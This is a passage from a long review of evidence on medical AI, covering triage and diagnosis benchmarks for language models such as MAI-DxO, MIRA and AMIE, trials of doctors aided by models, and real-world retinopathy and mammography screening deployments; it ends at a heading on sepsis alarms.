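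Adding measurements also changed the system's response to suicidal thoughts. In one high-risk scenario, a message directing the patient to crisis help appeared in all 16 answers without measurements and in none of the 16 with them. In another scenario, the message appeared in all 16 answers with measurements but in seven without them. In borderline cases, where either of two neighbouring letters was acceptable, 3.3% of answers shifted without an anchoring statement and 13.3% shifted with one.

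Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, argue that the form of the test caused much of the failure. The test's prompt told the system to rely only on the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried five other leading models on 17 scenarios of their own. On the asthma case, three models chose the emergency letter in 4, 6 and 0 of 25 attempts, but each advised emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. The other two, both Claude models, were right every time in both formats. Across all 17 scenarios, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1% when messages were written as a patient might type them and answers were unrestricted.

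This is good evidence that forcing a model to answer with a letter can hide sensible advice. It does not show that ChatGPT Health's advice was sound, because the three researchers could not test that product, which was unavailable in Australia. They also used language models to write the scenarios and score the free-text answers. When they ran the original prompts on the two emergency cases and then removed the restrictions step by step, some models improved and others got worse. ChatGPT Health's written explanations also recommended prompt assessment but not a visit to the emergency department, so its letter answers did not simply contradict its text.

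### Supplying the evidence to language models

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) varied the information more systematically in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They tested 34 language models on 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm or delay. The researchers sampled each model's answers repeatedly and counted a risky wrong answer as dangerously overconfident if the model kept choosing it. The extra material was medical knowledge about the question, not facts about the patient, so the study tests how models use supplied information in general.

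| Material supplied with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| A clinician's short explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| One search of an online radiology reference | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A multi-step search with a written summary | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
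| As many retrieved passages as the model could take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The clinicians who wrote the explanations knew the correct answers, so the second row is an upper limit that no hospital could reach. Still, more than three-quarters of the errors disappeared when the right information was present. The main difficulty was finding the relevant passage. Automatic searches recovered only a small part of the gain, and filling the prompt with passages increased the time by half with almost no benefit.

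Adding one distracting sentence lowered accuracy by 1.6 points but raised high-risk errors by about a third. The multi-step search was the most accurate of the automatic methods, but it did not reduce dangerous overconfidence compared with giving the models no help. A hospital that chose a system by accuracy alone could therefore end up with more confident mistakes than it would have had with a simple search. The models' consistency was of little use as a warning, since without extra material it averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors.

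The type of supporting material explained 43% of the variation in accuracy, and model family explained 9%. All the models could run on a hospital's own computers, and some were very small, so the strongest commercial systems might gain less from supporting material. High-risk answers were also concentrated in certain questions. Without supporting material, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk answer on each of the 15 worst questions.

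### Context a model lacks and context it misuses

Li, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *One Patient, Many Contexts*, use the term contextual error for an answer that seems reasonable from the record but is wrong because some context is missing or misunderstood. *Nature Medicine* published the argument in February 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*. The group, which includes Marinka Zitnik of Harvard, attributes these errors to training a model in one hospital, region or population and using it in another, and to training it on general literature, exam questions or narrow tasks that leave out the complications of real care.

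The examples cover specialty, place and social circumstances. A model trained on adult cardiology has to change its reasoning for a child. One that reads chest X-rays in a large referral hospital also has to work in a clinic where little other data exists. Instructions for a patient who has trouble reading medical text need different words from a letter to a specialist. A system that looks up evidence may find little that applies to people from poor regions or speakers of less common languages.

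Li and colleagues doubt that the usual remedies will scale. Careful prompting takes time that emergency doctors lack, retraining needs labelled examples from every setting, and privacy rules stop hospitals from sharing a model for further training. They propose "context switching", in which a model adjusts its reasoning during use without retraining. A cancer model might rely on tissue slides when they exist and use laboratory values and notes when they do not. A coordinating program might send each part of a case to a specialised component.

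Li and colleagues support this argument with examples. They did not test a model that switches context, or measure how often contextual errors occur and what share of all errors they make up. In TUN's *Why Most Medical AI Fails in Clinics*, Zitnik calls contextual errors "a broad limitation of all the types of medical AI models". The image studies suggest a more modest limitation, since the 2020 skin network had no patient details and matched dermatologists who had some.

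The definition also covers two failures that need different fixes. A model may never receive a fact, as when a participant in Bean's study left out a symptom or when Agarwal's program had no clinical notes. Or it may receive the fact and weigh it badly, as ChatGPT Health did with the ketoacidosis results. Context switching, which Li and colleagues describe as applying existing knowledge flexibly, is aimed mostly at the second failure. Finding a missing fact is a separate skill, which tests of sequential diagnosis measure.

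Models can misuse context even when the clinical facts do not change. A team at MIT tested four models on patients' messages after altering only the style, adding typos, stray spaces and slang. In simulated chats, accuracy fell by roughly 7%, according to Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice*. HealthDay's *Typos, Slang Trip Up AI Medical Assessments* adds that the models were more likely to tell women to manage at home, even after the researchers had removed every mention of gender. In follow-up work still under review, the same changes did not affect doctors' accuracy.

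Bean's results allow a rough estimate of how much each failure contributes. Missing information and poor communication caused nearly all the failures to name the disease, because the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had the whole scenario. But with the same complete scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, and participants who consulted them did so at most 44.2% of the time. Most of the errors about urgency therefore occurred even when no information was missing. In the ketoacidosis case, one of ChatGPT Health's answers similarly gave the right diagnosis but advised the patient to wait.

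## Simulated cases that unfold step by step

In Bean's study and the test of ChatGPT Health, someone had already gathered the facts and written them into the scenario. A doctor with an undifferentiated patient has to choose each question and test, and a poor choice early on can spoil the ones that follow. Suppose a piece of care takes six steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent and nobody catches them, the system gets through all six without a mistake 74% of the time (0.95⁶). If later steps catch 60% of the errors, only 2% of steps leave a lasting mistake, and the figure rises to 89% (0.98⁶). With *e* as the error rate at each step, *c* as the share of errors that someone catches and *n* as the number of steps,

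chance of a clean result = (1 − *e* × (1 − *c*))ⁿ

| Steps, each 95% right | No errors caught | 60% of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% |
| 6 | 74% | 89% |
| 14 | 49% | 75% |
| 27 | 25% | 58% |

In an experiment at Microsoft, doctors used roughly 14 questions and tests per case. PhysicianBench, a set of 100 tasks adapted from primary care doctors' written requests to specialists, involves an average of 27 calls to a patient-record system per task. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists PhysicianBench among recent tests of medical AI. The retinopathy program has to get only one step right. A system that was just as good at every step of a longer piece of care would fail far more patients, even if text were no harder to interpret than pictures.

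Real errors are not independent, which can make a multi-step case either more or less likely to go wrong. If the system failed on the same 5% of patients at every step, the other 95% would be handled without error. But in the 5%, whoever should catch the first mistake is already reasoning from it. A doctor who has settled on acid reflux, for example, is unlikely to order a second troponin test. The catch rate therefore matters as much as accuracy, and catching 60% of errors helps exactly as much as cutting the error rate from 5% to 2%. A further step can also bring in new evidence, so a long work-up may still be safer than a short one.

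### Microsoft's test of sequential diagnosis

In a test of sequential diagnosis, the solver starts with little information and must choose what to ask or order next. Nori, Daswani and colleagues built one at Microsoft from 304 consecutive teaching cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025). The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar caused by a tumour in a newborn.

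The solver first reads two or three sentences about a patient. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and has not improved on antimicrobial drugs. The solver can then ask questions, order specific tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the whole case file, including the answer, and releases only what a clinician could learn from each request. It turns down vague requests, such as "blood work", and does not interpret results. If one finding would settle the diagnosis, the solver gets it only by ordering the exact test that produces it.

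Solvers often asked for things that the published case did not mention. At first the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available", but solvers could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. It now invents a result consistent with the rest of the case, without labeling it as invented. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight, and after discussion decided none had given the diagnosis away.

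Another language model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, meaning the core disease is right and treatment would stay largely the same. Microsoft's own doctors independently graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five. In four of those, they thought the model had been too strict.

The benchmark also adds up the cost of each work-up. A run of questions counts as one $300 visit. A language model matches each medical test to an American billing code, which is priced from a large health system's 2023 price list. If cost were not counted, a solver could do well by ordering every scan. The price is also a rough proxy for things the benchmark does not measure, such as pain and waiting.

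Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate those diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the favourite and proposes tests that could disprove it.
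- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests, or gives a diagnosis if it is certain enough. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) contrasts this with most medical AI, which receives all the symptoms and results at once.

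One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had swallowed hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. With the panel, the same model considered poisons available to a patient in hospital, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any test, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

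In a 2025 comparison, 21 American and British generalists with a median of 12 years' experience worked through the cases in the same chat window.

| Solver | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the panel and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with the panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
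| Several o3 panels, with another choosing among their answers | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors saw only the 56 newest cases, while the systems worked on all 304. The systems did slightly better on the newest 56 than on the full set, so the difference in cases does not explain their lead over the doctors.

Most of that lead came from the underlying model. On its own, o3 was right about four times as often as the doctors. The panel added 3.3 points of accuracy, which could be due to chance, and cut the cost by 40%. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average gain across models was 11 points. The panel therefore helped a strong model mainly by choosing the next test better.

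Under the chain formula, a modest difference at each step could produce such a large gap. Someone who makes 14 choices gets all of them right in about 20% of cases if each choice is right 89% of the time, and in about 75% of cases if each is right 98% of the time. This is only an illustration, because a wasted question in Microsoft's test costs money but does not ruin the case.

*Science* published the final study on 22 October 2026, with stronger models and a fairer comparison. MAI-DxO was right in 83% of cases. 박 (2026) reports in the Korean news article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that generalists were right in 22% using their own knowledge and in 36% when they could use textbooks and internet searches. The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Сизов (2026) adds in the Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних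 випадках* that much of the improvement again came from the underlying models.

### Puzzle cases and lone generalists

The *New England Journal* picks its cases for difficulty and teaching value, and they are available online, so models may have been trained on them. To guard against this, Nori and colleagues hid the 56 newest cases from the developers until the methods were final. Most of these appeared after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on them as on the older ones. This safeguard weakens with each new model, since GPT-5.5's training data may include cases from early 2025. Still, memorization is unlikely to explain much of a gap that was already about 60 points in 2025.

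A more serious problem is that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. The test therefore shows how often a system finds the disease but not how often it raises false alarms, a limitation Nori and colleagues acknowledge. A system that always suspected something rare could do well on the journal's cases and still send large numbers of people with harmless chest pain for needless scans and biopsies.

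The comparison with doctors drew the most criticism. In the 2025 version, Microsoft barred the doctors from using search engines and language models, and The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* noted that they also lacked textbooks, colleagues and specialists to consult. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. The 2026 study partly addresses this criticism. Reference materials raised the doctors' score by 14 points, though it was still less than half the system's. But hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams, and no specialists took part.

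Nori and colleagues reply that no single doctor could master the whole range of cases, and ask whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with one physician or with a whole hospital of them. Dominic King, who runs health at Microsoft AI, told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in care is the widening gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply. This is a good argument where the alternative is a generalist working alone, as in a remote clinic, but it does not show that the system would do better than the specialist a patient in a large city would be referred to.

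### Emergency patients' records

One way to answer complaints about puzzle cases is to use the records of ordinary hospital patients. In 2024, Hager and colleagues required an earlier generation of language models to gather information from real hospital records. They warned in *Nature Medicine* that hospitals should not deploy such models until their limitations were addressed, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026).

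That work is now out of date as a measure of what language models can do with a hospital record. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (*Nature*, June 2026), Ferber and colleagues tested MIRA, a system developed in Dresden and Heidelberg, inside a sealed copy of an electronic health record. According to The Decoder, MIRA can choose among more than 85,000 options across eleven tools. It takes a history, orders laboratory tests and scans, interprets the results, and writes treatment plans that can include prescriptions, surgery and admission. A second AI program plays the patient and shares only what the real patient's file contains.

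The researchers used 574 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records, covering eight diagnoses. MIRA named the right disease in 87.8% of the 311 cases that ten physicians also worked through, compared with 78.1% for the physicians. MIRA ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, both already old when the paper came out.

Those patients' stories came from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, when they know the diagnosis and may well leave out unrelated symptoms. The researchers also excluded cases with incomplete documentation. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* that MIRA worked from histories that clinicians had already taken, cleaned and completed. Several of them work at a company called Atman Labs. Ferber's team concedes that its simulated patient may give a tidier account than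 a real patient would in an emergency.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested a model closer to the start of a case. *Science* published the final version in April 2026, without "superhuman" in the title. One of its six experiments used the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 model and attending physicians each gave a second opinion at three points, from triage, when staff first assess how urgent a patient's condition is, to admission. At each point, they worked from the text in the record at that moment.

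The model's task was hardest at triage, when it had the least information. It gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50 to 55% for the physicians, according to a *Science* account reproduced by Human Progress. The gap between the model and the higher physician figure is nine patients out of 76. The model also outscored the physicians at the later points. In one case, TechSpot reports, a patient with a clot in the lungs improved on treatment and then got worse, and the doctors suspected that the drug was failing. The model used the same records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with lupus, an immune disease, whose case the model got right.

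In the same paper, however, the model was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. For the woman with chest pain, that list includes a torn aorta, even though it is improbable. In addition, trained staff wrote the triage notes and had already decided which of the patient's remarks to include.

Microsoft also tested its system on American emergency admissions, where it was right in 80% of cases and the doctors in 47%. Begeek's *DxO : l’IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) describes the gains from the panel as limited in emergencies, which again suggests that the underlying models account for most of the system's accuracy. These patients were all ill enough to be admitted, so the cases still include too few healthy patients.

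### Interviews with actors and choices of treatment

In a 2025 *Nature* study by Tu and colleagues, Google's conversational system AMIE and 20 primary care doctors questioned actors playing patients by text chat in 159 scenarios. AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 78% of scenarios and the doctors' in 66%. In a 2026 version, the actors could also send skin photographs, ECGs and documents. The right diagnosis was among AMIE's top three in 80% of consultations and among the doctors' in 68%. Doctors seldom consult by text chat, which probably lowered their scores, and neither they nor AMIE could physically examine the actors.

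These studies test more than reading a finished case, because AMIE had to decide what to ask. But an actor who has learned the scenario gives the relevant fact when asked the right question, while a real patient who is frightened, or who thinks a symptom is too trivial to mention, may not.

The evidence about treatment is more mixed than the evidence about diagnosis. In Brodeur and colleagues' management experiment, o1 scored 89% and physicians scored 34%. In an earlier trial, published in 2025, GPT-4 scored 43.7% on five such cases and doctors scored 35.7%. If the two sets of cases were about equally hard, newer models have roughly doubled GPT-4's score, while doctors have performed about the same.

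MIRA, by contrast, requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for the physicians. It still omitted nearly half of them, although it named the right disease in almost 90% of cases. The models in Bean's study, when given the complete scenario, were also much better at naming a condition than at choosing a course of action.

*Nature* also published a study of AMIE's treatment plans in 2026. Liévin and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios, each with several visits, so the plan had to change with the patient's condition. AMIE could consult clinical guidelines and lists of approved drugs. Its plan for the first visit was appropriate in 95% of scenarios, compared with 72% for 21 primary care doctors. According to Nature Asia's summary, AMIE's management reasoning matched the doctors' overall, but its choices of tests and treatments were more precise and followed the guidelines more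 closely.

Topol reports in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* that AMIE answered 58% of difficult questions about medicines correctly, compared with 48% for doctors, even though the doctors could look things up. He regards the AMIE and MIRA findings as preliminary. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), the computational biologist Alfonso Valencia describes both as research developments, not systems in use in hospitals.

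Agreement with a guideline is also a weaker reference standard than a biopsy, because a plan can follow a guideline for the wrong disease. The woman with chest pain could receive a standard plan for a heart attack while her aorta was tearing. A better test scores the harm a plan could do. In NOHARM, specialists rated 4,249 possible decisions in 100 real cases that primary care doctors had sent to them. Among the 31 language models tested, the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* adds that models' safety was only moderately related to their scores on other medical tests.

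### Doctors with a model to consult

Hospitals are more likely to give such a model to their doctors than to let it work alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 or conventional resources on six written cases. The score covered the quality of their reasoning as well as the final answer. Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 76% and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

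The table compares this with two later randomised experiments. The 2025 trial on treatment decisions had 92 physicians. McDuff and colleagues at Google gave 20 internists 302 *New England Journal* cases and checked whether the right diagnosis was among their top ten. The last column is the doctors' gain from using the model divided by the gap between unaided doctors and the model alone.

| Experiment | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
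|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Hard diagnoses, top ten, 2025 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Treatment decisions, 2025 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

Doctors did better with a model in all three experiments, but never as well as the model alone. Radiologists in Agarwal's experiment had the same trouble with an image program, so the difficulty is not limited to text. The gap between doctors and the model narrowed most on treatment decisions, where the model's own lead was smallest. This may be because doctors can easily add a treatment they had omitted once someone suggests it, but must give up their own diagnosis to accept a different one. The three experiments were too small, and their scoring too different, to confirm this.

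A meta-analysis found a similarly modest benefit. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025) combined 15 studies, covering 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. Help from a language model raised diagnostic accuracy by a Hedges' *g* of 0.20, meaning that the averages for aided and unaided doctors differed by 0.20 standard deviations. The latest version, by Tretow, Ergon and colleagues, extends the search to June 2026 and covers 42 studies, according to Yesil Science. The estimated effect in that version is 0.22, with a confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.27.

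An effect size of 0.22 means that a typical doctor with a model does better than about 59% of doctors without one, compared with 50% if the model made no difference. The estimate hardly changed when the number of studies nearly tripled, although models improved greatly over the same years. Many of the pooled studies probably used older models, so the effect of the newest ones could be larger. The benefit varied widely between specialties and between models, and most of the trials were preprints or took place in simulations, so even this modest average benefit may not hold in clinical practice.

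### Facts that nobody has written down

These results refute part of the claim that AI's success has not carried over. Language models now outperform generalist doctors on long written cases, including cases in which the models have to choose the questions and tests themselves. Neither text nor multiple steps are an obstacle on their own, and the models' inability to reason through a case no longer explains the lack of progress in internal medicine.

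The cases cannot test how well a system collects facts from a patient who does not know which ones matter. The Gatekeeper answers questions about symptoms in clinical language, and Nori and colleagues compare the task to reviewing a medical record. MIRA's patient recites a summary, and o1 read notes written by triage staff. Sivanathan and colleagues give the example of a 41-year-old woman who tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She does not mention that it peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, which would suggest bleeding around the brain. The chatbot does not ask, and it arranges routine follow-up.

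A test of leading models on 1,000 simulated headache consultations supports the example. Given the full history, the models included the right diagnosis in their list of possibilities 97.5% of the time. When the testers removed information until only 20% of the history remained, the share of consultations in which a model reported that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and the list did not get any longer. A careful doctor with so little information would consider more diseases and ask more questions.

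False information also misleads models, whose average accuracy on a set of 10,932 questions fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when testers added a plausible falsehood. Patients misremember dates and the names of their medicines, and a model that builds on these mistakes will carry them through every later step.

Sivanathan and colleagues attribute the problem to training, which rewards a model for continuing text and being helpful but does not teach it that a missed catastrophe is far worse than an unnecessary scan. The hand sanitiser case suggests that instructions can partly compensate. When instructed to play one role that tracked possible causes and another that challenged the leading one, o3 asked about something the patient had not volunteered. But the Gatekeeper had the answer on file and gave it when asked, whereas a real patient might have denied drinking the sanitiser.

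Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess have arranged a study that will compare MAI-DxO's recommendations with doctors' recommendations for real patients in the emergency department and on the wards. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' outcomes.

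## Systems observed in everyday use

Some AI systems have been used with real patients for years, and researchers have studied the results. These studies include conditions that simulated cases leave out, such as hurried staff, slow connections and patients who never return. They cover both programs that read images and programs that read hospital records, so the two can be compared on similar evidence.

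### Retinopathy screening in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists when Google began testing its retinopathy program there in 2018, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) report in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, and the specialist usually replied one to two weeks later. Most nurses could tell that a retina looked abnormal but not how severe the disease was, so they could not decide on a referral themselves.

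This service suited AI unusually well because it already ran on one photograph and one decision. A national register listed the patients who were due. The specialist, who never met the patient, worked from emailed pictures and sent back a referral or an all-clear. Google only had to replace the specialist. Nobody had to redesign the nurse's questions or work out which test should come next, and a patient wrongly cleared one year could be photographed again at the next screening. An emergency department has no comparable step where a program could replace one reader and leave everything else unchanged.

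Even so, the program disrupted the clinics. Beede's team observed and interviewed nurses at 11 of them over eight months. The program rejected more than a fifth of the photographs because its developers had designed it to refuse any below a certain quality. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought the eye looked healthy.

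The internet connection also caused delays, because the program ran on remote computers and each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that, as part of the remedy, eye specialists began to review rejected photographs alongside the patient's medical records, which gave them some clinical context that the program lacked. A blurred picture then no longer led automatically to a referral. When the program did give a result, a nurse could refer a patient immediately. Several nurses also hoped to use its results to convince doctors who had dismissed the nurses' own readings.

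*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured the program's accuracy in 7,651 patients enrolled at nine primary care sites in the national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Regional retina specialists checked every photograph as a safeguard, and another group of retina specialists supplied the reference standard. The program caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

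The program therefore remained accurate in clinics. It referred 31.5% of the patients, some for disease and others for unreadable photographs or poor eyesight. If Thailand met its screening target and referred the same share, about 850,000 people a year would need an appointment, or about 4,250 for each of its 200 retinal specialists. Yuan and Lee made a similar point about capacity in their commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022). They also called several expected benefits "implied but unproven", including that patients who get an instant result will be more likely to keep their appointments. The study could not test this because it had no comparison group without AI screening.

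### Unreadable photographs and missed appointments in India

The same system has screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Researchers from Google and the Aravind eye hospitals drew a random sample of photographs about once a quarter and had American ophthalmologists grade them. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on 4,537 of these, taken at 45 sites. The system caught 97.0% of severe cases and correctly graded 96.4% of the rest as not severe. It graded the few severe cases it missed as moderate, which also leads to a referral. The sample leaves out photographs on which the three graders could not agree, so these figures probably overstate the system's accuracy slightly.

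The system rejected 947 of the photographs (20.9%), whereas the human graders rejected 596 (13.1%). It found disease needing referral in at most 906, so an unreadable picture was a more common reason for referral than visible disease. People over 60 were about twice as likely as younger people to have their picture rejected, perhaps because of cataracts and pupils that do not widen fully. Brant and colleagues note that Google chose a strict quality threshold to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis and a hospital could loosen it.

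Some commercial programs for detecting diabetic retinopathy raise many false alarms in everyday use. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) tested several at public clinics in northern India in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*. One FDA-approved program left the study after an interim analysis found too many false alarms. Of the remaining three, one reported retinopathy in 89% of eyes, while the reference grader found it in 27%. The best program detected 68% of the eyes with retinopathy and correctly cleared 96% of those without it.

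That program's developer improved it over four months, and the team then installed it at a health centre in Punjab, where staff prepared a dark room so that patients' pupils would widen. It caught 79% of the eyes that needed referral and cleared 98% of the others, but it found only about a quarter of the cases of swelling at the centre of the retina. It also classified 99.5% of the eyes as readable, whereas human graders judged 50 of the 686 unreadable. Of those 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, and the program had rejected none of the 21.

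The Punjab team also telephoned the 64 patients it had referred and reached 28. Only nine of the 28 had seen anyone about their eyes, and five of those nine had gone to places that offered no eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. The 36 patients the team did not reach might have gone, but two-thirds of those it reached had not acted on the result, and a more accurate reading of the photograph would not have helped them.

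Google's programme had provided more than a million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026, according to Hassidim and Chou's *Google Research at The Check Up* (2026). Americans have used this kind of software far less. Brant and colleagues cite a database of 107 million patients that recorded only 3,440 claims for AI retinal screening from 2019 to 2023, although the FDA had authorised the first such product in 2018. The contrast suggests that a shortage of specialists and a public programme organised around photographs matter as much as the software.

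### How far image AI has spread

By September 2026, the FDA had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI, none of which uses a language model. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* lists 1,230 in radiology (76%), 154 for the heart and circulation, 76 in neurology and 30 in anaesthesiology.

In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) report that radiology's share of these devices peaked at 85.5% in 2020 to 2022 and fell to 77.5% in the next three years. Their count of 1,430 devices up to the end of 2025 includes only ten in ophthalmology and nine in pathology, two fields where deep learning had some of its most famous early results. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports none in psychiatry, though the FDA also reviews psychiatric devices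 under neurology.

Lee and Youn attribute radiology's lead to its head start in data and to scanner manufacturers. Hospitals adopted a common digital format for scans in the 1980s and 1990s, decades before most other specialties had anything similar. Large established manufacturers, which often add AI to machines they already sell, obtained 93% of their authorisations in radiology. Neither explanation depends on images being easier to interpret than text.

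The register also overstates imaging's lead in diagnosis. Many of the radiology entries are general software for processing or managing images, and some programs that read records are not listed because they do not need authorisation. Wachter notes in *Premature Autopsy* that the rules are clear for image programs but vague for software that suggests a diagnosis or predicts a readmission. The sepsis model discussed below reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance.

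Authorisation is also weak evidence that a device benefits patients. About 96% of the devices were authorised through a route that requires the maker to show equivalence to a device already on the market, usually without a new trial. Lunde (2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*) searched trial registers and publications for the devices cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

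Radiologists have taken up AI programs more slowly than the number of devices suggests. In a 2020 American College of Radiology survey, about 30% said they used AI. Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, reports that most radiologists still do not find the programs make them faster, except for programs that screen for a single disease such as breast cancer. Most programs look for one thing, and hospitals may pay tens of thousands of dollars a year for each. In one demonstration, a program found a fracture in one forearm bone but missed one an inch away in the other, because its makers had not trained it on that bone.

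Wachter gives the example of a patient with unexplained weight loss. An abdominal CT scan could reveal any of hundreds of diseases, and the radiologist may need to compare it with an ultrasound from four months ago and an MRI from two years ago. This task is more like the work-up of the woman with chest pain than like reading a retinal photograph. Image AI has therefore succeeded mainly in the parts of radiology that involve answering a single question from a single examination.

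Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training new radiologists. The number of radiologists is still growing, according to a 2026 overview in Knowable Magazine. Experts in the overview say the remaining difficulty is knowing when to overrule a program that is usually right. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey, more than a quarter of the doctors said they had received no training in AI.

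### A hospital checks its mammography software

At the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, Sarah Eskreis-Winkler of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York described how her team had tested a mammography program before putting it into use. Many of the hospital's patients have already had breast cancer, and surgery and radiation change how the breast looks. The team had the program sort four sets of 200 old mammograms, two with cancer and two without, into high, intermediate and low risk. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025) reports the results for cancers.

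The maker had led the team to expect that more than 90% of cancers found at screening would get an elevated score. The program met that target, giving 73% of them a high score and 19% an intermediate one. But it marked the right place in the breast in only about 80% of them. A radiologist who follows a high score to the wrong spot may biopsy healthy tissue or dismiss the alarm. The program also scored 36% of the cancers that radiologists had missed as high risk, which suggests that it could catch some of them. The account gives no results for women without cancer, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the program would add.

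Google's researchers tested a mammography system at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect any woman's care. They tracked how many women it would have recalled for further tests and adjusted its threshold to suit the local service, according to Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*. Randomised trials have since measured what such systems add to screening, but a hospital with unusual patients still has reason to run its own test.

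### An alarm for sepsis

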